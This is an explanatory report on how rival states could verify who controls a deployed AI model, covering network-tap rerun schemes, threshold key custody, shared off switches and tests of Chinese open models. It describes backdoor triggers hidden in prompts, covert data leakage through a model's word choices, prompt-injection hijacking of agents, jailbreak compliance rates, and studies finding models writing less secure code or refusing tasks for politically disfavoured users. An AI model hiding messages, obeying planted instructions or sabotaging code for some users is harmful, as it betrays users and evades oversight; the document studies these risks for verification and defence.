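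Such a check could reassure a rival or threaten it, depending on who receives the result and what they can do with it. Two states could agree to let each other learn roughly where their chips are, without giving each other the power to stop those chips from running. A chip that reported only to Washington and needed Washington's permission to start would give the United States another means of control.

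### A scheme without a jointly trusted chip

Both difficulties arise because one side has to trust a complicated device that the other side could have tampered with. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft by Naci Cankaya, proposes a way to avoid this. Cankaya, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, published the draft partly to invite corrections. He assumes the hardest case, in which each side is a government that colludes with all its companies and has some of the world's best hackers.

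Cankaya doubts that two rival states could ever agree on a trustworthy processor. Researchers have shown that someone can sabotage a chip by changing only the trace impurities in its silicon, which is almost impossible to see even with an electron microscope. He also notes that three decades of work on nuclear arms control produced no complex electronic device that both sides trusted. In his scheme, each side therefore trusts only its own computers, and both sides inspect the simple optical parts that connect them.

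The most important part is the optical splitter, which copies everything that passes through a cable. In its simplest form it is two glass fibres fused together, so that light entering one divides between both. It contains no electronics in which anyone could hide something. An inspector can examine it under a microscope, or swap it for another and take the original to a laboratory.

The verifier installs a recording device on the cables into and out of a group of AI machines. The device hashes the traffic in fixed slices, and the verifier receives only the hashes. The device runs no software and cannot interpret what it hashes, which leaves attackers little to exploit. The developer keeps the traffic and a manifest of which slices contain which requests.

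The developer needs protection as well, because a device made by its rival has access to its customers' messages. A splitter on the outgoing cable gives the developer a copy of everything the device sends, so it can compute the same hashes and check that nothing else is leaving. The device might still hide information in the timing or wavelength of its light pulses, so the developer's equipment converts the signal into electrical form and sends it on as new pulses, timed independently of the originals. A second splitter gives the verifier's device a copy of the new signal, to confirm that the developer hasn't altered the hashes.

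Later, the verifier selects some of the hashes, and the developer must bring the matching traffic, along with the model and settings used, to a sealed room inside the same data centre. The room contains at least three small groups of computers from separate suppliers. The developer trusts one group, the verifier another and a third party the last. Each group checks that the traffic matches its hashes, runs the model again and compares the result with the recorded answer. Inspection software then checks whether the model is on an agreed list and whether the use was permitted. If all the groups reach the same verdict, they send it out over a cable that both sides can watch. The ministry's questions, the answers and the weights stay in the data centre.

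The verifier needs fast AI chips for these reruns and may not have any it trusts. Cankaya suggests using a small, simple computer that the verifier does trust to give the chips the question but withhold the recorded answer. A rigged chip could then produce a matching answer only by doing the calculation.

A secret system prompt would be hard to hide from this procedure. The model's answer depends on everything it reads, so a rerun without the secret prompt would usually produce a different answer. If the developer brought the prompt into the room, the software could compare it with the agreed one. The procedure would detect unapproved updates in much the same way, because the rerun would fail if the developer brought the old weights, and the software would reject new weights that weren't on the list.

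### What a sample would tell the ministry

Rerunning every answer would take about as much computing as producing them, so Cankaya relies on random samples, with the same 3/*n* bound as for tests of a finished model. If 300 checks find no violations, the upper bound on violations is 1 per cent of traffic. With 10,000 checks it is 0.03 per cent, regardless of the size of the data centre.

These limits are less reassuring for a single customer. Cankaya considers a group of 200,000 AI chips that answers about 17 billion requests a day. A rate of 0.03 per cent would allow roughly five million improper answers a day. If the ministry sent 3,000 of those daily requests, 10,000 random checks a day would include one of the ministry's requests about once every 570 days. The host could therefore tamper with every answer the ministry received and probably escape notice for more than a year.

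The ministry would be much better protected if the verifier sampled the ministry's requests separately, which the manifest should make possible. Rerunning 300 of its 3,000 daily requests would have about a 96 per cent chance of exposing a host that altered 30 of the answers, but only a 10 per cent chance if the host altered just one. The verifier can also rerun old requests for as long as the developer keeps the traffic. The ministry could therefore ask for a rerun before acting on advice about a banking panic or a border incident.

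Cankaya argues that a state that wants to keep its cheating secret is fairly easy to deter, because one failed check could expose it. He draws on a result from cryptography that cheating isn't worthwhile when the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from being caught exceeds the expected gain. As with audits of training, the threat of exposure would do less to deter a host that needed to cheat only once, in a crisis.

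Storing the traffic would give the ministry better evidence about who was answering its questions, but it would also make those questions easier for the host state to obtain. A developer that now deletes conversations quickly would have to keep them for as long as the agreement required. Attestation combined with confidential computing is meant to keep the operator from reading the data, so a ministry that cared most about secrecy might reasonably prefer it despite the problems with the signing key.

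Cryptographic proofs could eventually replace the sealed room. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one chip to prove that a model with 13 billion weights had correctly processed 2,048 tokens. A hundred chips could produce about 11,000 such proofs a day, enough for the 0.03 per cent limit, while using 0.05 per cent of his hypothetical data centre. He estimates that a model 100 times larger would need ten times as many chips for the same number of proofs, but he extrapolates from much smaller models. The proofs also use whole numbers, whereas AI chips round fractions, so a proof may not exactly reproduce the chip's answer.

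### Untested parts

Nobody has built the full system. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) gives the most detailed design for part of it, a gateway that all traffic would pass through. The gateway hashes messages and removes places where the developer could hide outgoing information. For example, it writes random numbers over many of the technical labels attached to each data packet. Neither side could trust the other to choose these numbers, so each commits to one before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines them. The result is unpredictable as long as at least one side chose honestly.

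The researchers' software simulation handled about 39 million bits per second, but a single data-centre cable may carry 100 billion. They think faster hardware can close the gap, since other teams have built similar filters for such cables. They also think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months.

A harder problem is that the developer could hide information in the answers themselves. A model often has several plausible next words, and the choice among them can encode a message. A rerun exposes most such tricks, but if it tolerates small rounding differences, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token can still get through. With 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens a second, this comes to

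200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

At that rate, a one-terabyte file, which might be the weights of a large model, could leak out in less than three days. This is a worst case, in which every chip is busy and the developer controls all the outputs. Exact reruns would nearly eliminate the leak. Cankaya argues that they are possible if the developer records details such as the type of chip, the software version and how many requests the machine processed together, but his software for reproducing the arithmetic is an unoptimised prototype.

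The gateway doesn't limit hidden messages going in. Anyone can send a prompt, so a state agent could hide a backdoor's trigger in an ordinary-looking question. A rerun would reproduce the backdoored answer, so the two answers would match. Inspection software might flag the answer as harmful, but this would be difficult for the same reason that auditors had difficulty finding secret loyalties. Cankaya lists backdoors among the open questions.

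The scheme also assumes that information leaves only through the watched cables. A developer could try to signal by radio, by sound or along the power lines, and the verifier would need sensors, filters and guards to prevent it. Cankaya aims to limit such leaks to less than about a thousand bits per second, because stopping them completely is probably impossible. That rate would be far too slow to carry a model's weights but fast enough for a short secret report.

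A failed check would not by itself prove cheating. A cosmic ray, a software fault or a false declaration could produce a mismatch, and a developer that expected the benefit of the doubt could blame its violations on malfunctions. But if the verifier treated every fault as a violation, the agreement would soon collapse. Both sides would have to agree beforehand how to investigate failures and how many unexplained ones to tolerate. Cankaya leaves those terms to the negotiators.

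He wants the equipment to cost less than 10 per cent of the machines it monitors, ideally less than 1 per cent, and to take weeks or months to install. These are targets, not estimates from a working system. He designed the scheme mainly for models in use. During training, thousands of chips constantly exchange enormous amounts of data, so the verifier would have to either place its recording devices around the whole cluster or tap the much faster cables inside it. For now, the rival would have to rely on the developer's records of training.

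### Which checks concern control

Cankaya's scheme belongs to a larger body of work on verifying AI treaties, most of which concerns limits on dangerous development. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker of the American research organisation RAND and colleagues, describes six layers of checks. One uses security features in the AI chips. Two use equipment outside the chips, one with network taps and the other with sensors that measure quantities such as electrical power. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and espionage. The researchers want each layer to work largely independently, so that a cheat who defeats one still has to get past the others.

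This independence would be valuable to a rival worried about control. If the US government secretly ordered an American developer to change its system prompt and the chip maker cooperated, attestation might miss the change. A network tap or an engineer who objected might still expose it. But the government could weaken several layers at once if it also forbade staff to talk to inspectors or delayed the inspectors' visas. The researchers recognise that the effectiveness of whistleblowing and interviews depends on how many people take part in a violation and how well they keep it secret. Changing a prompt might involve very few people.

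*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten methods for finding unauthorised training and unauthorised data centres, including satellite images, customs records and monitoring of electricity use. A satellite can show that a building gives off a lot of heat, but not whose instructions the model inside is following. Only the proposed inspections of developers, which include interviews and audits of code and training records, bear directly on who controls a model.

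Two of Scher and Thiergart's three main goals are to locate AI chips and to show that known chips aren't carrying out a large training run. For example, they would allow a group of 128 chips to exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with the outside. The group could still answer users' questions but couldn't contribute efficiently to training across many sites. This would limit what a state could build, but the state could still use a model on those 128 chips for any purpose.

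| Check | Readiness | What it could show about control |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation by AI chips | Available for ordinary commercial use, but not secure against a major state | Which weights and program answered, and which system prompt if the software measures it |
| Network taps with reruns in a sealed room | Many parts exist, but nobody has built the full system | Which model and instructions produced the sampled answers |
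| Power meters and similar sensors | Needs more research | How much computing took place, but not for whom |
| Limits on data flow between groups of chips | Probably needs only minor changes to existing technology | Little, though they could slow the removal of weights |
| Location checks and chip counts | Inspectors could start counting now, but remote checks need better protection for keys | Where an undeclared copy might be running |
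| Satellite, customs and financial records | Governments already use them for other purposes | Almost nothing directly, though they may reveal a hidden data centre |
| Whistleblowers and staff interviews | Could start with little preparation | Secret orders or undisclosed changes, if someone knows of them and speaks |
| National intelligence | Already in use | Potentially any of these, but other countries can't easily check the findings |

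Scher and Thiergart estimate that one kind of secure device could be ready to fit to existing chips in less than two years. They think most of the approaches they describe need years of research, though physical access can often substitute for missing technology. Inspectors could count chips and install cameras almost immediately, but this helps less with establishing who controls an AI, which they can't do by visiting without instruments. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative expects that a scalable verification system for highly sensitive computations may take a few years of intense effort, including large investments in data-centre security.

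The biggest remaining gap is in detecting private copies. Baker and colleagues study only computing that uses thousands of AI chips for several months, the scale needed to train a leading model. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips, perhaps only a single rack of machines. A security service could keep that rack in a basement, where power meters and satellites designed to find large data centres would probably not detect it. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep the weights inside one data centre, then monitoring that data centre closely. This would work only if nobody had taken a copy before the monitoring began.

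## Dividing the weights, the off switch and the votes among several states

Inspectors may never be able to rule out a hidden copy of the weights, but several governments acting together might make such a copy useless. If the host state holds only an encrypted file and cannot unlock it without other governments, the ministry can judge whether enough of them would have helped, instead of having to find out what the host did in secret. One such arrangement is threshold custody, in which several holders each keep part of a key and a set number of them must act together to use it.

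### How to split a key

The Israeli cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. Suppose that three holders want to share the secret number 5 so that any two of them can recover it. The calculation uses arithmetic modulo 17, in which numbers run from 0 to 16 and then start again, so 17 becomes 0 and 19 becomes 2. Whoever splits the secret picks a random multiplier, here 3, and uses the line

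*y* = 5 + 3*x* (mod 17)

Holder 1 receives the value at *x* = 1, which is 8. Holders 2 and 3 receive the next two values, 11 and 14. The secret is the value at *x* = 0, which nobody receives.

Two points determine a line, so any two holders can recover the secret. Holders 1 and 2 see that the value rises by 3 at each step, so they subtract 3 from holder 1's value of 8 and get 5. Holders 1 and 3 see a rise of 6 over two steps, which gives the same answer.

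From its own share, holder 1 knows only that the secret plus the multiplier equals 8 modulo 17. The secret could be 0 with a multiplier of 8, or 9 with a multiplier of 16, since 9 + 16 = 25, which is 8 modulo 17. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one multiplier, and the multiplier was chosen at random, so all 17 secrets remain equally likely and holder 1 learns nothing about the secret. In ordinary arithmetic with positive multipliers, holder 1 could have ruled out every secret above 7.

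A higher threshold needs a curve in place of the line. If any six of nine holders should be able to recover a secret *s*, the curve is

*y* = *s* + *a*<sub>1</sub>*x* + *a*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sup>2</sup> + … + *a*<sub>5</sub>*x*<sup>5</sup> (mod *p*)

with five random multipliers and a prime number *p* larger than any possible key. Six points determine this curve, while five holders together know as little about the secret as one holder did in the small example. The holders would split only the short key that unlocks the weights, and could store the enormous encrypted file anywhere.

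Whoever splits a key in this way has seen the whole key. The holders can avoid this if each chooses a secret and a line that encodes it, then gives every other holder one point on that line. Each holder then adds up the points received. The totals lie on a new line, whose secret is the sum of all the original secrets, and nobody has seen that sum. But this method protects only the key, so it can't rule out that someone copied the weights before encrypting them.

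### MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI"

In January 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill proposed threshold custody in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, as one part of his plan for a single international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI here means AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people can. MacAskill calls the project "Intelsat for AGI", after the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. He wants to prevent any one country from controlling the even more capable systems that might follow.

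The project would have nine founding members. Five of them, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, provide essential parts of the supply chain for advanced chips. Other countries and very large companies could buy shares. Members would agree not to train models above a certain size without the project's approval. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, to do the work.

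The project would, if technically feasible, encrypt the model's weights and give each founding country a part, and two thirds of the founders would have to agree to decrypt them. Half the computing would take place in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to off switches for the data centres. MacAskill intends these measures to guard against the United States taking full control once the project had succeeded.

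Votes would depend on shares. The United States would hold 52 per cent and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to countries that keep the project's rules, and the remaining 23 per cent would be for sale. A simple majority would settle most questions. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. These decisions include when to deploy a model, when to release its weights and what limits to place on its instructions, for example to prevent it from being loyal to a single country.

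| Action | Who could do it | Who could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decision | The United States alone | Only the United States |
| Major decision | The United States with at least five other founders and two thirds of the votes | The United States, any four founders, or any group with more than a third of the votes |
| Unlocking the weights | Any six founders | Any four founders |
| Switching off a data centre | Apparently any founder | A host state that disconnects the switch |

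All founders count equally toward unlocking the weights, unlike in the votes. Nine founders can form 84 groups of six, and 28 of those groups leave out the United States. Six allies could therefore break the agreement by unlocking the weights and running the model on machines outside American territory, even if the United States had voted against it. The United States would need five partners to unlock the weights, and four allies could stop it by refusing.

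The voting rules restrain the United States less than they appear to. If every share carried a vote, the United States and the other eight founders would together have 67 per cent, just enough for a major decision. But companies' shares carry no votes. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent and only the remaining shares counted, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5 per cent, which is more than the required two thirds. The only remaining check on it would be the rule that six founders must agree.

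Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes the core idea as giving other countries influence over a small number of decisions while the United States runs the project day to day. This makes American agreement more likely, but it doesn't address much of what a finance ministry fears. The list of major decisions omits the wording of a system prompt, small updates and an individual customer's access, so the United States could apparently decide these alone.

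### The author's doubts and China's absence

MacAskill presents the plan as work in progress that he doesn't intend to pursue, and he expects many of its details to be wrong. In the notes to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a newsletter version of the same text, he says he has become more hesitant about the idea. He now thinks it less likely that AI will improve itself explosively, and more likely that commercial incentives will make it safe. He also suspects that the United States would refuse to give its partners off switches. As a milder alternative, each founding state could own a fixed share of the project's chips and destroy that share if it thought others were breaking the agreement. That would give the allies some leverage, but the United States would keep its half of the chips.

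The draft treaty that accompanies the plan sets out the votes and the location of the data centres but mentions neither the off switches nor the divided weights. Negotiators would still have to write the clauses on these two measures, which limit the host most.

China isn't a founder, because MacAskill assumes that the United States would not accept it. He would invite it to join later, and he leaves Taiwan out of the founding group partly to make that easier. If China joined, it could buy shares and votes but would hold no part of the key. If it stayed outside and kept the rules, it would receive restricted access to the models and a share of the profits. It would also receive another promise, this one from the nine member governments, that they would not use AI to violate its sovereignty.

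The proposal therefore offers much more to Germany than to China. Any six founders would consist of American allies, with or without the United States, and Chinese officials might distrust a group led by the United States almost as much as the United States alone. MacAskill prefers a coalition of democracies, which Chinese officials have no reason to prefer. He thinks democratic countries are more likely than authoritarian ones to reflect on moral questions, compromise and trade. He also expects the members to insist on checks against one another, which would make the coalition less likely than a single democracy to become authoritarian.

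The cryptography would instead allow the secret to be divided between the nine founders and China. If the secret is 5, it can be written as 12 + 10 modulo 17. The founders could split the 12 among themselves by the usual method while China held the 10. Neither side could then unlock the model alone, even if all nine founders agreed. But either side could also refuse indefinitely, so a model that both needed might stay locked during a dispute about something else.

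### When the model is running

An encrypted model can't answer questions in the ordinary way, because the chip has to multiply by the actual weights. Suppose that six founders approve a model for use. Readable weights would soon be in the memory of machines in the United States, and officials who took over one of the buildings could copy them. A cable that carries 100 billion bits per second would move one terabyte of weights in

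8 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits ÷ 10<sup>11</sup> bits per second = 80 seconds

After that, the United States would not need the key and the other founders could not withdraw their consent. Secure processors are meant to keep readable weights inside the chip, but they have so far failed against attackers with physical access to the machine.

The founders could require a new approval whenever a machine loads the weights. But machines in a large data centre fail and restart all the time, so governments would probably let software give the approval, and it might approve a restart ordered by soldiers as readily as one ordered by engineers. Threshold custody works best for a model in storage. It could keep a host from using an older version that the project had withdrawn, or a new one the founders considered too dangerous to deploy, as long as nobody had kept a readable copy.

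The off switch has a similar weakness. If a founder's shutdown signal has to travel to a data centre in Virginia, engineers there can disconnect the receiver and the machines will keep running. Nick Bostrom, in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), suggests instead that several countries regularly send signed messages to the data centre, which would run only while enough of them arrived. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, any six could stop the machines by no longer sending theirs. Cutting the cable would also stop the machines. To keep them running without the messages, the host would have to replace or alter the hardware that checks for them, which should take longer than disconnecting a cable and might give the other countries time to respond.

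A shared off switch can also make a customer's access less secure. Suppose that any one of nine governments can stop the service, and that each has a 2 per cent chance of doing so wrongly in a given year. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.98<sup>9</sup> ≈ 17 per cent

With a shared off switch, nine governments could cut off the ministry's service instead of one. A shared switch also would not have kept Anthropic's two models available after the US directive of June 2026, because a partner can use it to stop a service but not to continue one. To keep its service running, the ministry needs machines outside the host state and enough keyholders there to unlock the weights without the host. MacAskill's plan could provide both, because the eight other founders would have half of the computing power and could supply the six shares needed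 to unlock the weights.

Splitting the encryption key doesn't protect against copies made before the split. During training, thousands of chips work on readable weights for months, and the company's engineers need access to the machines throughout, so a state agent could copy the weights at any time before they are encrypted. The founders could run the training under the same custody rules, but the weights would be just as exposed while in use.

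The founders can also lose control of models derived from the original. Fine-tuning produces a new set of weights, which the founders must lock separately. A developer can also train a second model on the first one's answers without seeing its weights, as Anthropic has accused Alibaba of doing with Claude. Many of the people who know how to build a replacement would be in the host state. MacAskill's ban on large training runs outside the project is meant to prevent such a replacement, so locking the weights can't work without effective checks on secret training.

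### Computing without unlocking

In principle, the keyholders could run a model without ever making its weights readable, because it is possible to calculate with shares. Suppose that the three holders of the secret 5 also split the secret 4 with the line 4 + 2*x*, which gives them shares of 6, 8 and 10. Each holder adds the two shares:

| | Holder 1 | Holder 2 | Holder 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of 5 | 8 | 11 | 14 |
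| Share of 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Sum (mod 17) | 14 | 2 | 7 |

Any two of the sums are enough to recover 9, which is 5 + 4, though no holder has seen either number. For example, the step from 14 to 2 is 5 modulo 17, and 14 − 5 = 9.

The holders can add two secrets without communicating, but they have to exchange messages to multiply them. A language model performs billions of multiplications for each token it produces, along with other steps that are even harder to do on shares. In 2023, a system in which three parties computed jointly took about five minutes to produce one token from a model with 7 billion weights. An ordinary AI chip does this in a few hundredths of a second. At five minutes per token, a 300-token answer, about two paragraphs long, would take 25 hours.

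Researchers have since found faster methods, but leading models are much larger, and messages between holders in different countries would take longer than messages between computers in the same laboratory. Homomorphic encryption avoids most of these messages by letting one computer calculate on encrypted numbers and return an encrypted answer, but it too typically needs thousands of times as much computing as the ordinary calculation.

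If encrypted computing became efficient enough, the keyholders would have a continuing veto, because they would have to help decrypt every answer. But a data centre of the size Cankaya considers, handling about 17 billion requests a day, would need nearly 200,000 joint decryptions a second. For now, encrypted computing might suit a small model that answers a few very sensitive questions, but not a service for the public.

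### Moving the machines

The founders could also put the machines outside the suspected state's territory. If the data centre were in a neutral country, the United States couldn't seize the weights by sending police to the building. But the neutral country's own police could seize them, and a small state might find it hard to refuse a demand from a great power. The chips and the engineers might also still come from the United States.

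Hosting a model in a rival state better protects that state's access to it but makes the weights harder to keep secret. If an American model ran in Beijing, the US government could not switch it off by ordering its developer to close the building. But China could probably extract the weights, and the developer would need American permission to send them there. The two governments might exchange models so that each held something the other valued, but each could then alter its copy in private.

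A mixed arrangement could put the building in one country, guards from a second country inside it and part of the key in a third. The host could still storm the building, but not quietly, and the guards might have time to cut the power and erase the machines' memory. This would protect the weights only if the guards could act before anyone copied them, and 80 seconds gives them little time.

### Sharing ownership but not custody

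Bostrom's "Open Global Investment" proposal leaves the weights with a company. One or more corporations, probably in the United States, would develop AGI, and people and governments around the world could buy shares in them. *Open Global Investment comparisons and critique* explains that the corporations would have to accept this investment and follow safety rules set by their government. In one version, Bostrom suggests even rival states could hold up to about 20 per cent each. The host government would commit not to nationalise the company or force foreign shareholders to sell.

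Bostrom mainly argues that property law has been tested for much longer than any new institution for governing AI. Investors already trust courts and stock exchanges with enormous sums, and wealthy people in many countries would have a personal reason to resist a seizure. The arrangement could also begin immediately, since several large AI companies are already publicly traded. It would spread the profits more widely than an American state project, which would exclude about 96 per cent of the world's population.

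In the online discussion of *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, one reader objected that President Trump had left the United States unable to guarantee anything to foreign governments. A respondent pointed out that foreigners still buy American assets and that interest rates on long-term government bonds are not especially high. If foreigners still trust American property rights after losing faith in other American commitments, the respondent argued, those rights may be the best foundation available.

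The reply gives a rival some reason to expect its dividends, but much less reason to think that the host won't control the AI. A shareholder can vote for directors, but the directors must obey the host's law, and a state with a fifth of the votes can lose every ballot. The United States can also block foreign investments or limit the information that foreign investors receive. Owning shares in Anthropic would not have given a foreigner access to either of its models on 13 June 2026.

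The same discussion describes a "dual veto", in which a project would need approval from both the company and the host government. This is an improvement on a state laboratory, where the government decides alone. From a Chinese official's point of view, however, both vetoes would be held in the United States. Bostrom accepts that rivals would probably continue their own projects, and he is open to further safeguards such as data centres abroad and the reversed off switch. With enough of these safeguards, his plan would resemble shared custody.

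### What happened with Intelsat

Intelsat shows that a leading state can share control of an important technology and later accept a smaller share. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, traces its history. In 1962 the US Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to set up a global satellite system with other countries. The United States had a large technical lead and could have built the system alone, but it wanted to beat the Soviet Union in the contest for prestige and needed other countries to host ground stations.

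In 1964 the United States signed interim agreements with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. Votes depended on expected use, which gave the United States 60.1 per cent, and new members could never reduce its share below 50.5 per cent. COMSAT managed the system. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 per cent. For some of these, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly that share, so the United States could then pass the decision with their votes, and the Europeans could delay it but not block it for ever. In practice the members made most decisions unanimously.

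Intelsat's first satellite went up in 1965, and its network covered every continent by 1969. Permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 capped the American share of the votes at 40 per cent and ended COMSAT's management of the network after a transition that lasted until 1979. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

The United States had accepted from the start that it would lose influence. It cared most about early choices, such as the type of satellite, and everyone expected its technical lead to shrink. MacAskill borrows this idea by making his proposed treaty temporary, with permanent terms due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. But Forethought notes that if the American lead in AI grows instead, the United States may be less willing to give up control later. A host with a much more capable model could also find it easier to ignore the treaty.

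Intelsat did little to reassure the Soviet Union, the main rival of its leading member, the United States. The Soviet Union set up its own system, Intersputnik, in 1971, though it remained small. Governments also kept their most sensitive military traffic off Intelsat. Members had some physical control because they could own and run the ground stations in their countries. A finance ministry that uses a foreign model over the internet controls no comparable equipment. Satellites also could not be copied quickly, as model weights can.

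### The key to the internet's root zone

The internet's Domain Name System, which translates website names into the numerical addresses computers use, already uses threshold custody. A forged entry could send a ministry's staff to an impostor's site. The top level of the system is a short list called the root zone. Computers can check that list through a chain of digital signatures that begins with one master key. ICANN, an American non-profit that coordinates the system, generated the first such key in Culpeper, Virginia, in 2010, with volunteers from more than ten countries present, according to ICANN (2010).

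IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies* lists when staff have used the master key, normally four times a year. They typically use it to sign the working keys that will protect the root zone for the next three months. The master key is inside a device that is never connected to a network and can destroy the key if it detects tampering, as a volunteer explains in APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025). Seven volunteers at each site control access to the cards that activate the device, and at least three must take part. Seven others hold cards that protect a backup, and any five of them can restore it.

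External auditors also attend, along with staff from ICANN and from Verisign, the American company that prepares the working keys (CircleID, *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies*, 2023). Before anyone uses the master key, Verisign confirms that the hash of the file on the ceremony's laptop matches the hash of the file it sent.

Yet both sites are in the United States, one in Culpeper and the other in El Segundo, California, according to Stackscale's *Root DNSSEC KSK Ceremony*. American police could enter either building regardless of the volunteers' nationalities. The volunteers' control also depends on their ability to travel. In April 2020, during the pandemic, several of them sent their physical keys to ICANN's staff, who signed nine months of working keys at once while the volunteers watched by video.

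Other countries can tolerate this arrangement partly because abuse would be hard to hide. The signatures are public, so network operators anywhere could notice a false one and, with some disruption, set their computers to trust a different key. A thief who stole the key would have nothing useful to run in private. The device also needs to work only a few times a year, when witnesses can watch each step. An AI model, however, needs its weights for every token, and a host that copied them could use them without the other keyholders seeing any sign of it.

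## Running open weights at home

A government that cannot get a share of the key can instead use open weights, which a developer has published for anyone to download and run. An ordinary ministry can do this. DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, has 671 billion weights and takes up about 671 gigabytes at one byte each. An Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so five can hold the model, and a standard server with eight has memory left for the calculations.

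### What a local copy changes

Neither the developer nor its government can withdraw a model stored on the ministry's own disks, so an order like the June 2026 directive would not interrupt the ministry's work. The weights and the system prompt change only when the ministry's staff change them, so the developer cannot update the model silently. The ministry can also use the model without sending its questions abroad. Just Security, in an article critical of Chinese models, accepts that a model running entirely on American hardware sends no data to China.

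A ministry that runs a model on its own server still has to control that server's connections. Many organisations now use models as agents that can send email and run programs. An attacker can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in a document it reads, and the hijacked agent could then send the ministry's files abroad.

Who holds the weights no longer matters much once they are open, because anyone can run an altered copy, including the host state's security service. After a user downloads the weights, orders to the developer have little effect on that copy. An earlier order could still have shaped the weights, though, and the downloaded copy will include any disposition trained into them.

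The ministry also needs chips. The US government used Nvidia hardware when it tested two Chinese open models in 2026. Close American allies can buy such chips without a licence, but a ministry in China or certain other countries would need either American permission or Chinese chips. A ministry in any country also depends on the developer to keep releasing models. If the developer stops, or its government forbids it to continue, the ministry still has a working model, but one that falls further behind each month.

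### What American officials found in Chinese models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, has published the main official tests. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions. With a common jailbreak, that model answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

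These are serious defects, but they are not evidence of loyalty to China, because a model that follows instructions hidden in an email will follow anyone's, including an American spy's.

CAISI also found that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models. Results can depend heavily on the language of the test. In a later test, which CAISI reported in December 2025, answers from Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 per cent of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7 per cent in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. A ministry that tested the model only in English would have missed most of this agreement.

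CAISI is not a neutral tester, because its parent department imposed the June directive and Lutnick, the commerce secretary, used the DeepSeek results to call reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". But CAISI has also published findings that favour Chinese developers. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that none of 31 publicly known attacks hijacked GLM-5.2, an open model from the Beijing company Z.ai, and judged the model potentially more robust than the other Chinese open models CAISI had tested. In July 2026, however, the security company F5 scored GLM-5.2 at about 47 on its index of resistance to attack, well below a Qwen model at 81. A ministry would be wise to test its own copy in the setting where it plans to use it.

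### Political words and insecure code

A more troubling result came from CrowdStrike, an American security company. Its *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes an experiment on R1's raw weights, without the filters that DeepSeek's own app might add. The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks and combined each with 121 versions of the system prompt. They added nothing to one version and used the others to say who the code was for, such as a financial institution or an organisation run by Uyghurs. They ran each combination five times, which gave 30,250 answers per model. Another AI scored the code's security, and its scores matched a human expert's on 91 per cent of a sample of 85 answers.

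R1 wrote insecure code in 19 per cent of cases when the prompt had no added details. Lawfare reports a rate of 16 per cent for a Western open model. R1's rate rose to 27.2 per cent when the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. R1 also refused 45 per cent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, sometimes after planning a full answer in its scratchpad.

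The Tibet figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Each version of the prompt produced 250 answers, so 27.2 per cent is 68 insecure answers, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. If the baseline also comes from 250 answers, chance would produce an increase this large about once in 70 comparisons. CrowdStrike made 120 comparisons, so chance could easily produce one or two such results. Its stronger evidence is that several of the significant increases involved groups that Beijing regards as hostile.

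CrowdStrike sells security products, so independent replication matters. In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a researcher who posts as gersonkroiz reports finding no noticeable effect after testing two of the political triggers and a control on 20 tasks, each run five times. The effect remains unconfirmed, but this result does not refute it. With only 100 answers per trigger, the test would miss the difference about seven times in ten even if CrowdStrike's rates were exactly right. The replication also rated some 85 per cent of R1's ordinary code as insecure, which left little room for an increase, and gersonkroiz notes that CrowdStrike had left out many details of its method.

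The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton ran a related test in May 2026 on four newer Chinese models and one American model. Its report, *What's in America's Code?* (2026), compared the code each model wrote for an unspecified user with the code it wrote for a US government agency. It also measured how often the models refused to build tools dealing with subjects sensitive in China for American agencies.

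| Model | Change in vulnerability score for a US government user | Refusals on China-related tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | +130% | 54% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | No change | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (American) | −18% | 2% |

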